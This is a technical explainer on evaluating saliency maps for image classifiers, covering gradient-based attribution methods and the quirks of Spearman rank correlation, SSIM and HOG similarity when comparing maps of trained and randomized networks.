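# Comparing saliency maps without ground truth: rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity

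## Explanation maps and the lack of a correct answer

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a number for each category, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which compute these numbers through many simple arithmetic steps. The steps use millions of weights, numbers that training fits to labelled examples. A person can learn almost nothing from reading the weights about why a given photograph was classified as a gazelle. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which take a model and an input and score each pixel for its part in the model's output. The array of scores is called an explanation map, or more commonly a saliency map, and people usually view it as a heatmap beside the photograph.

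Many such methods exist, and they produce different maps for the same photograph, but nobody knows which map is right. Researchers who still want a quantitative evaluation often compare maps with each other. They keep the image and the method fixed, change the model, and calculate how similar the new map is to the old one. The usual measures are Spearman rank correlation, structural similarity (SSIM) and the correlation of histograms of oriented gradients (HOG).

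### How the methods turn a class score into a map

Let $x$ be the input, a list of $d$ numbers (one per pixel for a grey image, three per pixel for a colour one). In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) write the model as a function $S$ that takes $x$ and returns $C$ scores, one for each class. The score for class $c$ is $S_c(x)$, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score. Methods usually work on the score before the softmax, the last step, which turns scores into probabilities. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explain that they do this because the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

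An explanation map is a function $E:\mathbb{R}^d\to\mathbb{R}^d$ from the input to an array of the same shape. The notation leaves out the model, though $E$ should also depend on it.

The simplest method is the gradient:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the class score changes when one pixel changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues argued from the linear model $S_c(x)=w\cdot x+b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ is a sensible measure of how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights.

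Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel's value, $x\odot\partial S_c/\partial x$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. However, a pixel with the value zero scores zero whatever the model does. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black is coded as zero, the map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

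Both methods fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 produced the whole output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, accumulates gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$, a neutral input such as a black image, to the actual input:

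$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)=(x-x')\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

In the example the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average of one half, times the distance of 2, gives $x$ a score of 1, which is the full change. The same holds in general: the scores add up to $S_c(x)-S_c(x')$, a property known as completeness. The baseline should itself get a score near zero, a condition that *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) repeats. On a linear model with a black baseline, integrated gradients reduces to gradient times input. (Adebayo and colleagues print half that value. Completeness rules the half out, though a constant factor would not alter the ranking of the pixels.)

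Raw gradient maps also look speckled. SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, averages the maps of $n$ copies of the image with random noise added:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E(x+g_i),\qquad g_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that the maps looked best with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's pixel range, and that they changed little beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. Both judgements were made by eye.

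Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes how the gradient is calculated. Backpropagation computes a gradient by passing a signal backwards, layer by layer, from the class score to the pixels. A ReLU unit outputs $\max(0,z)$, and ordinary backpropagation stops the signal at any ReLU unit whose output was zero on the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also stops the signal at any ReLU unit where the signal is negative, so the result is no longer the gradient of the class score.

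*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts from the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each recording where some visual pattern occurs. It averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and the map is $\text{ReLU}\big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\big)$. On VGG, a widely used image network, the map has only 14 × 14 cells, so it must be stretched to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the stretched map pixel by pixel by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

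Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, redistributes the class score backwards. In its basic rule, unit $i$ receives from each unit $j$ above it a share of relevance in proportion to its contribution $z_{ij}$, the activation of $i$ times the connecting weight:

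$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

A small constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator prevents division by numbers near zero.

These methods are equivalent under some conditions. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that this LRP rule becomes gradient times input when $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the activations are piecewise linear and the denominators include the bias terms (the constants added at each unit). *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that integrated gradients with a zero baseline also reduces to gradient times input if the model's output scales in proportion to its input. A ReLU network without bias terms meets both sets of conditions. All three methods produce the same map for such a network, so their agreement is not evidence that the map is correct.

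### Signed and absolute maps

Most of these methods produce positive and negative scores. A signed map keeps both, while an absolute map keeps only their magnitudes. For Grad-CAM the two maps are the same, because its last step removes negative values.

The meaning of a sign depends on the method. In an LRP map, a positive score is evidence for the class and a negative score is evidence against it. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* colours the former red and the latter blue. In a gradient map, a positive score means that brightening the pixel would raise the class score. Smilkov and colleagues found that maps of absolute values were clearer on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs. They suggested that this is because a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient, while a white ball on a dark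 background has a positive one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are always white on black, the sign keeps a stable meaning. Their explanation is a fair argument for dropping signs when a person will look at the map, but a weaker one when two models are being compared, because a difference in sign on the same image means that the same change to the pixel moves the two models' scores in opposite directions.

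### Why nobody can supply the correct map

A human outline of the object is the obvious candidate for a correct map. Simonyan and colleagues expected influential pixels to coincide with the object's location. They entered boxes drawn from their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest and had an error of 46.4 per cent with five guesses. Selvaraju and colleagues used the same kind of test to rank methods. With one guess on a VGG network, Grad-CAM had an error of 56.5 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent for gradient maps.

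Those figures measure how well a map finds objects, but the model may have used something other than the object. Wang and colleagues describe a classifier that labels a husky as a wolf because of the snow behind it. A correct map would mark the snow and fail the localization test, while guided backpropagation, which tends to redraw the input, can mark the dog and pass. A model can also use evidence outside the object without making an error. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a map for a cabbage butterfly gives some credit to the leaf under it. A test that counts credit inside a box would penalize the leaf pixels, even though a leaf may be good evidence for a butterfly. A map may look odd because of the model or because of the method, and Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could distinguish the two.

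Knowing every weight in a network does not settle how much each input contributed to the output. For example, the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ rises from 0 to 1 when its input moves from the baseline $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients assigns all of this increase to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the straight path between the two points. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost-sharing, switches the inputs on one at a time and averages their effects over the possible orders, so each input gets one half. Both divisions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, call the preference between the two methods somewhat subjective. An image has thousands of pixels to divide a single class score among, which leaves far more room for disagreement. Researchers narrow it with axioms such as completeness, but the choice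 of axioms is also open to dispute.

Another approach is to build a dataset in which the relevant features are known in advance. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, warns that a method's success on such a dataset may not carry over to real data. The early literature relied heavily on visual inspection. Smilkov and colleagues write that "there is no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation", and they inspected 200 random images to see whether the highlights fell on the object. Chaszczewicz writes that none of the gradient methods up to SmoothGrad had a quantitative evaluation. That overlooks the localization errors reported for Grad-CAM, but, as the husky example shows, those errors don't measure whether an explanation is correct.

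### Faithfulness, model dependence and plausibility

Much of the confusion about explanation maps comes from conflating three properties. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a map reflects how the model arrived at its output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the map is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws this distinction for language models and notes that an explanation can have either property without the other; where the explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. *Model dependence* is less demanding and requires only that the map change when the model changes.

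Human ratings and localization tests assess plausibility. Faithfulness tests alter the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. Similarity scores between two models' maps assess only model dependence.

A faithful method must depend on the model to some degree, since a procedure that doesn't use the model can't show what the model did. The usual example is an edge detector, which traces the outlines in an image without using any model. Adebayo and colleagues show that its output closely resembles some explanation maps. But depending on the model isn't enough to make a method faithful. A procedure that used the network's weights to seed a random pattern would produce a new map for every model without explaining any of them.

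The word "model" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the function a network computes or the way the network implements it. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs on every input get identical maps, even if their weights differ. The gradient and integrated gradients meet this requirement, but LRP in general does not. A change in an LRP map may therefore reflect an internal change to the network that leaves its outputs the same.

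### From two models to one score

Every comparison follows the same chain. It takes two models $S$ and $S'$, an input, and one explanation method, which yields two maps. Some preprocessing $p$ prepares the maps, a measure $m$ turns the pair into a number, and an average over $N$ images gives the published figure:

$$\bar m=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}m\Big(p\big(E_S(x_n)\big),\,p\big(E_{S'}(x_n)\big)\Big)$$

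A different choice at any link can give a different result.

The second model may be the trained network with some or all of its weights replaced by random numbers, or a network trained on shuffled labels. These two comparisons test different properties of a saliency method. In either case, both maps should explain the same class. A randomized network will usually rank a different class first, so if each map explains its own model's top-ranked class, the similarity score mixes the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the class.

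The images matter most for methods that multiply by the input. Where an MNIST digit has a background of zeros, gradient times input is zero in both maps, so they agree there for any two models. The method's settings also affect the comparison. Integrated gradients depends on its baseline, and two SmoothGrad maps of the same model differ slightly because each run draws new noise. Grad-CAM on a VGG network upsamples 196 values to 50,176 pixels (224 × 224), so neighbouring pixels have similar scores in both maps.

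Preprocessing can change how similar two maps appear, but it is easy to overlook because papers often give it a line or a footnote. Suppose three pixels score 0.9, −0.5 and 0.1 under one model and −0.9, 0.5 and −0.1 under the other. Taking absolute values makes the two maps identical, although the signed maps are exact opposites. Colour images also require merging three channels into one score per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value, while Shrikumar and colleagues summed the channels, so a pixel with the scores 0.6, −0.6 and 0 gets 0.6 under the first rule and zero under the second. Adebayo and colleagues then scale every map to the range from −1 to 1, and acknowledge that this can hide features of particular methods, such as the total that integrated gradients preserves. If randomization shrank all scores to a tenth of their size, the scaled maps would show no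 difference. Smilkov and colleagues observed that a few pixels have far higher gradients than the rest, and that a map may look almost entirely black unless the scores are capped, for instance at the 99th percentile. Scaling by the largest value also pushes all the other pixels towards zero when a few scores are extreme.

The choice of measure determines which differences between maps affect the score. Rank correlation compares maps pixel by pixel, without regard to which pixels are neighbours, while SSIM compares small windows and HOG similarity compares edge directions. The same pair of maps can therefore score high on one measure and near zero on another. Averaging the scores over images then hides their spread. A method whose maps stay the same on half the images and change completely on the other half can have the same mean as a method whose maps all change by a moderate amount.

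## How rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity are calculated

All three measures are older than explanation maps. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed rank correlation in 1904 as a statistic for any two lists of measurements. Engineers developed SSIM to score how badly compression had damaged a photograph, and histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) come from software for finding people in photographs. Adebayo and colleagues chose the measures to cover "a broad notion of similarity". They calculated rank correlation on both signed and absolute maps, but SSIM and HOG similarity only on signed maps. They also limited SSIM and HOG similarity to maps of ImageNet photographs, because both measures suit natural images and the MNIST digits have a somewhat artificial structure.

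### Spearman rank correlation

Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the scores of pixel $i$ in two maps $A$ and $B$, each with $n$ pixels. The first step replaces every score with its rank within its own map, from 1 for the lowest to $n$ for the highest. Pixels with equal scores share the average of the ranks they would have occupied. The measure is the Pearson correlation of the two lists of ranks, $r_i$ and $s_i$, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

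$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2\;\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

It equals 1 when both maps put the pixels in the same order and −1 when the orders are exactly opposite. If neither map contains ties, the formula simplifies to

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},\qquad d_i=r_i-s_i$$

Here is the calculation for two signed maps of five pixels:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
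|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in $A$ | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Score in $B$ | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rank in $A$ | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank in $B$ | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $d_i^2$ | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so $\rho=1-108/120=0.1$. With absolute values, both maps become (0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and $\rho=1$. The maps differ only in the signs of two pixels, yet the two scores are far apart, so a rank correlation is hard to interpret unless the paper states whether it was calculated on signed or absolute values.

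Any rescaling that keeps the scores in order, such as doubling or cubing them, leaves the ranks and hence $\rho$ unchanged. But scaling can change the ranks in absolute maps, because Adebayo and colleagues take absolute values only after scaling, and there are two ways to scale a map to the range from −1 to 1. Dividing by the largest magnitude keeps zero at zero. Stretching the map so that its lowest score becomes −1 and its highest becomes 1 usually moves zero. For example, division leaves three pixels with the scores −0.2, 0 and 1 unchanged, so their absolute values are 0.2, 0 and 1. Stretching turns the scores into −1, −0.67 and 1, with absolute values of 1, 0.67 and 1, so the first pixel is now tied for the highest rank. If a paper reports only the target range, readers can't tell which method it used.

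Rank correlation does not depend on where the pixels are. If we shuffle the pixels of both maps in the same way, each pair $(r_i,s_i)$ stays together, the sums in the formula contain the same terms in a different order, and $\rho$ does not change. Two maps that each show a clear outline of a bird therefore have the same rank correlation after the shuffle turns them into speckle, though a person would judge the two cases very differently.

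The other feature that matters in practice is that every pixel counts equally. In most explanation maps a small share of the pixels has high scores and the rest is faint background. Imagine two maps that agree exactly on which 5 per cent of pixels score highest, while the order of the pixels within each group is random. On a scale from 0 to 1, ranks have a variance of 1/12. If the top group is a fraction $p$ of the pixels, the average ranks of the two groups differ by one half, which gives a covariance of $p(1-p)/4$, and therefore

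$$\rho = 3p(1-p)$$

For $p=0.05$ this is 0.14. If the top 5 per cent of pixels were also in the same order in both maps, $\rho$ would rise by only about 0.0001. In the reverse case, where the 5 per cent of pixels that score highest in $A$ score lowest in $B$ and all other pixels keep their order, $\rho$ is about 0.71. The pair of maps with the same most important pixels gets the far lower score because the background supplies 95 per cent of the ranks. Some researchers therefore compare only the top-scoring pixels. Ties can also raise the score, since pixels that are zero in both absolute maps share the lowest rank in both.

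### SSIM: means, variances and covariance in small windows

Zhou Wang and Alan Bovik published the forerunner of SSIM, the universal quality index, in 2002. They stated that "no human visual system model is explicitly employed", as Nilsson and Akenine-Möller recall in *Understanding SSIM* (2020). In 2004 Wang, Bovik, Hamid Sheikh and Eero Simoncelli turned the index into SSIM by adding small constants to prevent division by zero.

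SSIM is calculated in small windows, one around each pixel. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Image* (2014) gives two reasons: image statistics and damage usually vary from place to place, and the local scores map where the damage is. The 2004 version uses 11 × 11 pixel windows and gives the central pixels more weight. Adebayo and colleagues used 5 × 5 windows.

Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the means of the two maps in one window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ their variances, and $\sigma_{AB}$ their covariance. SSIM multiplies three factors, which its designers named luminance, contrast and structure:

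$$l=\frac{C_1+2\mu_A\mu_B}{C_1+\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2},\qquad c=\frac{C_2+2\sigma_A\sigma_B}{C_2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2},\qquad s=\frac{C_3+\sigma_{AB}}{C_3+\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

Apart from the constant, $s$ is the Pearson correlation of the pixels in the window. With the usual choice $C_3=C_2/2$, the product of $c$ and $s$ simplifies and the formula becomes

$$\text{SSIM}=l\cdot\frac{C_2+2\sigma_{AB}}{C_2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

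The score for the whole image is the mean over all windows. The constants are $C_1=(0.01L)^2$ and $C_2=(0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the data range, the difference between the highest and lowest possible pixel values. The user specifies $L$, or the software estimates it. For maps scaled to $[-1, 1]$, $L=2$, so $C_1=0.0004$ and $C_2=0.0036$.

According to *DSSIM* (2022), which adapts SSIM to floating-point data, the measure lies between −1 and 1, equals 1 only for identical images, and is negative only where the covariance is negative. The last property depends on having no pixel values below zero, which is true of photographs but not of signed maps.

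SSIM is closer to ordinary squared error than its reputation suggests. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller cite earlier work by Dosselmann and Yang, who found that a version without the constants tracked local mean squared error almost perfectly over a range of images, with a coefficient of determination between 0.93 and 1. The algebra shows why. Within a window, the mean squared error is $\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\sigma_{AB}+(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2$. If the two means are equal, the first factor is 1 and the formula rearranges to

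$$\text{SSIM}=1-\frac{\text{MSE}}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

SSIM is then one minus the squared error divided by a measure of how much the two maps vary in that window. The constant $C_2$ is added to the denominator, so errors much smaller than $C_2$ hardly lower the score.

#### What the constants do in faint regions

In a photograph most windows vary far more than the floor. Explanation maps are different, because most of their scores are close to zero. Take two patches that have nothing to do with each other, with zero means, zero covariance and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The first factor is 1 and the second is $C_2/(2\sigma^2+C_2)$. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, derive the general form of this expression, with two separate variances, in a proof that random noise can bring SSIM close to its minimum. The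 same expression also shows when unrelated patches score high:

| Standard deviation of both patches | $L=1$ | $L=2$ | $L=255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.997 |

With the correct range of 2, unrelated patches score 0.82 if they are faint and 0.02 if they are strong. These scores assume zero covariance. In a 25-pixel window the covariance is rarely exactly zero, but the chance deviations largely cancel in the mean over thousands of windows. If both models' maps have faint backgrounds, their SSIM can therefore be high even if nothing in the backgrounds matches.

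The last column shows that every pair of maps looks nearly identical if the user declares the range of an 8-bit photograph for maps that run from −1 to 1. It is easier to make a smaller error by declaring no range. According to a warning in the *skimage.metrics* documentation, scikit-image, the Python library that Adebayo and colleagues used, then assumes a range of 2 for floating-point images. That is right for signed maps between −1 and 1, but it is twice the true range for absolute maps between 0 and 1. For those maps, $C_2$ is four times too large, and unrelated faint patches score 0.82 instead of 0.53. Adebayo and colleagues report their window size but no data range.

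Scaling by an extreme pixel has a similar effect. If the largest score is 50 times the typical one, the typical pixel ends up at 0.02, as in the top row of the table, so one bright pixel in each map can raise the SSIM of everything else. Binder and colleagues normalize each map by its second moment instead of its maximum. The second moment is the average of the squared scores, and it depends much less on any single pixel.

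#### Means near zero, and signs

The first factor, $l$, is extremely sensitive when one of the means is close to zero, because the squared means are in its denominator. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller compared images of a single uniform grey. A white image and a nearly white one had an SSIM close to 1, but a black image and a nearly black one, with the same difference of 2 grey levels out of 255, got a low score although the difference was hard to see. Comparing black with a grey of only 26 out of 255 brought SSIM almost to zero.

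For signed maps, zero is the middle of the range, and most windows average close to it. If a window has a mean score of 0 under one model and 0.05 under the other, then $l=0.0004/0.0029$, or about 0.14. If the same maps are stored as grey images, with −1 as black, 0 as mid-grey and 1 as white, the means become 0.5 and 0.525 on a scale from 0 to 1, and $l$ rises to 0.999. The second factor stays the same, because the variances and $C_2$ shrink in proportion. The way a map is stored can therefore change a window from a near-total mismatch to a near-perfect match, although it should not affect a comparison of explanations.

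SSIM on signed maps is an unreliable guide to whether an explanation has reversed its signs. If $B$ is the exact negative of $A$, a window with a mean of zero and $\sigma=0.3$ has an SSIM of −0.96, close to the expected −1. With $\sigma=0.02$, SSIM is +0.64 because $C_2$ outweighs the negative covariance. If a window with $\sigma=0.3$ has a mean of 0.3 in $A$ and −0.3 in $B$, both factors of SSIM are close to −1, so their product is +0.96.

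Negative covariances also cause a problem for multi-scale SSIM, which raises its factors to non-integer powers. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller point out that a negative factor raised to such a power has no real value, so the program may return an undefined result. Negative covariances are unusual for photographs, but signed maps will often have windows with them.

#### Shared edges and smooth slopes

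A strong edge shared by both maps can keep SSIM high even if the maps disagree around it. Suppose two windows contain the same edge, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second factor is 0.97, compared with 0.42 for the same noise without the edge. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller observed this effect in a computer-generated scene, where SSIM was very high in a wide band around every sharp edge, although the noise was equally strong further away. If explanation maps follow the outlines of the input, those outlines alone will keep the score high.

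The constants also raise the scores of smooth maps in another way. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller compared a ramp from dark to light with its mirror image at several resolutions. The structure factor was 0.86 at 256 × 256 pixels, −0.10 at 64 × 64 and −0.90 at 16 × 16, although each pair showed the same two ramps. In a larger image, the ramp rises less from pixel to pixel, so the variance within a window falls below the constant.

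Grad-CAM maps vary little within an SSIM window, because stretching the coarse grid on VGG spreads each cell over 16 × 16 pixels. If the score rises by 0.1 from one cell to the next, the variance within a 5 × 5 window is about 0.00008. If the second map falls at the same rate there, SSIM's second factor is still 0.92. Two Grad-CAM maps can therefore slope in opposite directions over much of the image with little reduction in SSIM. The reduction comes mainly from the first factor, in windows where the maps' average scores differ.

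### HOG similarity: comparing the directions of edges

Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) in 2005 to describe images so that a classifier could recognize people in them. These "gradients" are differences between neighbouring pixels, not the gradient of a class score. When the image is a gradient map, HOG takes differences between neighbouring gradient values.

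scikit-image's *Histogram of Oriented Gradients* sets out the procedure in five steps. The first is an optional square root of the pixel values, which reduces the effect of shadows in photographs. The library's reference page forbids it for images with negative values, so it is out of the question for signed maps.

The second step calculates the local change at every pixel. In the copy of the library's code that Farmonaut hosts, the vertical change $g_y$ is the value of the pixel below minus the value of the pixel above, and the horizontal change $g_x$ is the value to the right minus the value to the left. Together they give each pixel a strength and an angle:

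$$m=\sqrt{g_x^2+g_y^2},\qquad \theta=\text{atan2}(g_y,g_x)\bmod 180^\circ$$

In the third step the library divides the map into square cells and builds a histogram for each cell, by default with nine bins of 20 degrees each. Every pixel in the cell adds its strength $m$ to the bin that contains its angle. For example, a pixel with $g_x=0.4$ and $g_y=0.3$ has a strength of 0.5 and an angle of about 37 degrees, so it adds 0.5 to the bin from 20 to 40 degrees. The histogram does not record where in the cell the pixel was.

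The fourth step normalizes the histograms in overlapping blocks. With the default of 3 × 3 cells, a block holds 81 numbers. The default method, L2-Hys, divides them by their Euclidean length, caps each at 0.2 and divides by the length again. If a block contains one entry of 10 and four entries of 1, the cap reduces the advantage of the strong entry from a factor of ten to a factor of about two. (The notes in scikit-image's documentation still list a different method, L1, as the one in use, though the function's own default is L2-Hys. Anyone who wants to reproduce a published score should check the version.)

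The last step joins all the blocks into one long list $h$. HOG similarity is the Pearson correlation of the two lists:

$$\text{HOG}(A,B)=\text{corr}\big(h(A),h(B)\big)$$

Adebayo and colleagues used cells of 16 × 16 pixels on maps for Inception v3, an image network with a 299 × 299 pixel input. Each map holds 18 × 18 whole cells, which leaves a strip of 11 pixels along two sides outside any cell. With the default blocks and bins, the list has 20,736 entries, while the map has 89,401 pixels. An interior cell belongs to nine blocks and a corner cell to one, so the middle of the map influences the score more than the corners do.

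#### Why a map and its negative get the same score

If every score in a map changes sign, $g_x$ and $g_y$ also change sign, so the strength $m$ stays the same and the angle turns by 180 degrees. This can change the histogram only if the bins cover a full circle rather than a half circle. LIMSWiki's *Histogram of oriented gradients* describes both versions. The hogpp library has a setting for this and uses the half circle by default, according to its *API Documentation*.

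The scikit-image reference page does not mention the choice, but the copy of the code on GitVerse, a code-hosting site, takes every angle modulo 180 degrees. The example pixel with an angle of 37 degrees has an angle of −143 degrees in the negative map, and adding 180 returns it to 37. All strengths and angles are unchanged, so a map and its exact negative have identical histograms and a HOG similarity of 1. Calculating HOG similarity on signed maps, as Adebayo and colleagues did, therefore does not detect a complete reversal of signs.

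Full-circle bins would help only partly. They would distinguish a low-to-high step from a high-to-low step, but not a thin bright line from its negative. The line has a rise on one side and a fall on the other, and its negative has the same two changes in the opposite order, so the cell's histogram is the same for both.

#### What normalization does to faint regions

Block normalization removes overall strength, so making all the scores in a block a hundred times smaller barely changes the 81 numbers after they are divided by their length. This holds for all but the faintest regions in the Farmonaut copy, where the constant that prevents division by zero is only 0.00001. If both maps contain unrelated background noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, the SSIM of the background is above 0.999, but HOG normalizes the noise to full strength and the two sets of histograms agree no better than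 chance. This alone may give a map that is clean on the object and faintly noisy elsewhere a high SSIM and a low HOG similarity.

### How the measures respond to the same change

The three measures give different results on a small example. Map $A$ has 224 × 224 pixels, all zero except for a vertical line one pixel wide with a score of 1. Map $B$ is the same except that the line is one pixel further to the right.

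Rank correlation is just below zero (−0.004), because the two lines share no pixels. For SSIM with 5 × 5 windows, a window that contains both lines scores −0.24 and a window that contains only one scores about 0. But 214 of the 220 window positions across the image contain neither line, so those windows are identical and score 1, which brings the mean to 0.97. HOG similarity is exactly 1 as long as the line and its neighbouring pixels stay inside one column of cells. It is hard to say which number is correct. A one-pixel shift is irrelevant if the line marks the edge of a tumour, so a HOG similarity of 1 is appropriate there. The shift does matter if the question is whether two models rely on the same pixels, because these two do not.

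In the next case, the two maps share only the places where they are strong. Both consist of independent random noise, a hundred times stronger in the left half than in the right half. Signed rank correlation is about 0, since no pixel's score in one map predicts its score in the other. With absolute values, both maps rank nearly all the left-hand pixels above the right-hand ones, and the formula $3p(1-p)$ with $p=0.5$ gives 0.75. After scaling to the range from −1 to 1, the mean SSIM is about 0.5, because the left half scores close to 0 and the faint right half close to 1. HOG similarity gains from the shared pattern only in blocks that cross the boundary, so it would be higher if strong and weak areas alternated every few cells. Someone could therefore argue from the 0.75 alone that the explanation survived, or from the signed rank correlation that it had vanished.

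Added noise lowers all three measures, but in different parts of the map. Rank correlation falls mainly because noise reorders the faint pixels. In SSIM, noise in a flat window begins to matter when its standard deviation is roughly the square root of $C_2$, or 0.06. Noise in one map with a standard deviation of 0.02 leaves the second factor at 0.9, while noise of 0.2 lowers it to 0.08. In a window where both maps share a pattern with a standard deviation of 0.3, noise of 0.2 lowers the factor only to 0.82. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller saw the same effect in a photograph with evenly spread noise, where SSIM was lowest in the dark areas.

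Blur mainly reduces contrast. If it halves the contrast of a high-contrast window ($\sigma=0.3$) and leaves the pattern in place, SSIM's second factor is 0.81. If it flattens the window completely, the factor is 0.04. Reduced contrast lowers HOG similarity less, since normalization restores most of the contrast, but blur also removes the directions of fine texture. Under rank correlation, a smooth map keeps its order after a light blur, while a speckled map is reordered because each pixel is averaged with neighbours whose values are largely unrelated to its own.

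The table lists these responses for a map $A$ and an altered copy $B$. Entries marked "Derived" follow from the formulas, and the others are based on the named source.

| Change from $A$ to $B$ | Spearman, signed maps | Spearman, absolute maps | SSIM, signed maps | HOG similarity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores multiplied by a positive constant | 1 | 1 | Falls, unless later scaling restores the range | Practically 1 | Derived |
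| Other rescaling that keeps the order | 1 | 1 if the order of the magnitudes also stays the same | Usually falls | Usually high, because edges keep roughly the same direction | Derived |
| Sign flip of the whole map | −1 | 1 | Close to −1 in strong windows with a mean near zero; positive in faint windows and in strong windows with a mean far from zero | 1 | HOG: code on GitVerse; rest derived |
| Random sign flips, pixel by pixel | About 0 | 1 | Near 0 in strong windows, near 1 in faint ones | Falls, but stays above 0 if strength varies between neighbouring cells | Derived |
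| Shift by a pixel or two | High for smooth maps, near 0 for speckle and thin lines | The same | Falls around fine detail; flat windows stay near 1 | Changes little while details stay in their cells | HOG: scikit-image, on small changes in pose; rest derived |
| Blur | High for smooth maps, lower for speckle | The same | Falls where contrast disappears | Keeps large edges, loses fine texture | Derived |
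| Added noise | Falls, mainly through faint pixels | The same | Falls most in flat windows, once the noise is strong compared with $\sqrt{C_2}$ | Falls most in flat blocks | SSIM: Nilsson and Akenine-Möller, on dark areas; threshold and rest derived |

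## Controlled experiments: trained models against randomized ones

To test an explanation method with similarity measures, researchers need two models known to differ. The simplest pair is a trained network and a copy of it with random weights. The copy has learned nothing, so a map that shows what the trained network learned should not reappear when researchers apply the method to the copy.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) first made this comparison in a short workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They used 200 images per dataset and compared maps only by rank correlation, because they thought a map was mainly useful for ranking the parts of the input. They concluded that random networks produce maps "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained networks. On Inception v3, the correlations for the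 gradient and integrated gradients fell at first and then held steady through much of the randomization, while gradient times input changed the most. The paper does not state whether the ranks came from signed or absolute maps. The full paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, calculates both, responds to a critical note by Sundararajan and Taly, and no longer treats all the methods alike.

### Replacing the weights layer by layer

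Adebayo and colleagues start from a linear function, where any change to the weights changes the gradient map. They argue that a method for deep networks should also respond to the weights if people are to use it for debugging, since the weights hold everything the network learned from its data.

The model randomization test has two forms. The first, cascading randomization, starts at the output. It replaces the weights of the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores, with random values. It then randomizes the layer below as well, and continues until no trained weights remain. After each step, researchers generate a new map for the same image and compare it with the map from the fully trained network. The first step already makes the class scores random mixtures of trained features, so the score that the original map explained no longer exists long before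 the cascade reaches the input.

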